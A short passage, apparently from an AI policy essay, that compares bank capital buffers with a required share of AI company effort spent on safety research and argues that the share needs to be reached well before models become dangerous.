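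A bank's capital buffer is also easier to measure than a safety share. Banks can argue about risk weights, but their capital appears in audited accounts. A regulator doesn't have to decide whether each pound is really capital, whereas an auditor of safety shares has to decide whether each project that serves two purposes counts as safety research.

Capital is also a stock, while a safety share is a rate of work. A bank that reaches 2.5% the day before a crisis has the buffer's full protection, but a company that reaches 25% the day before its models become dangerous has only just started doing safety research at the full rate. As in Gan's model, the safety knowledge a company has already built up protects it, so it needs to reach its full share well before the danger level. A regulator releases the buffer when the crisis arrives, but a company that cut its safety share at that point would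 be giving up research just when it could study the dangerous models directly.
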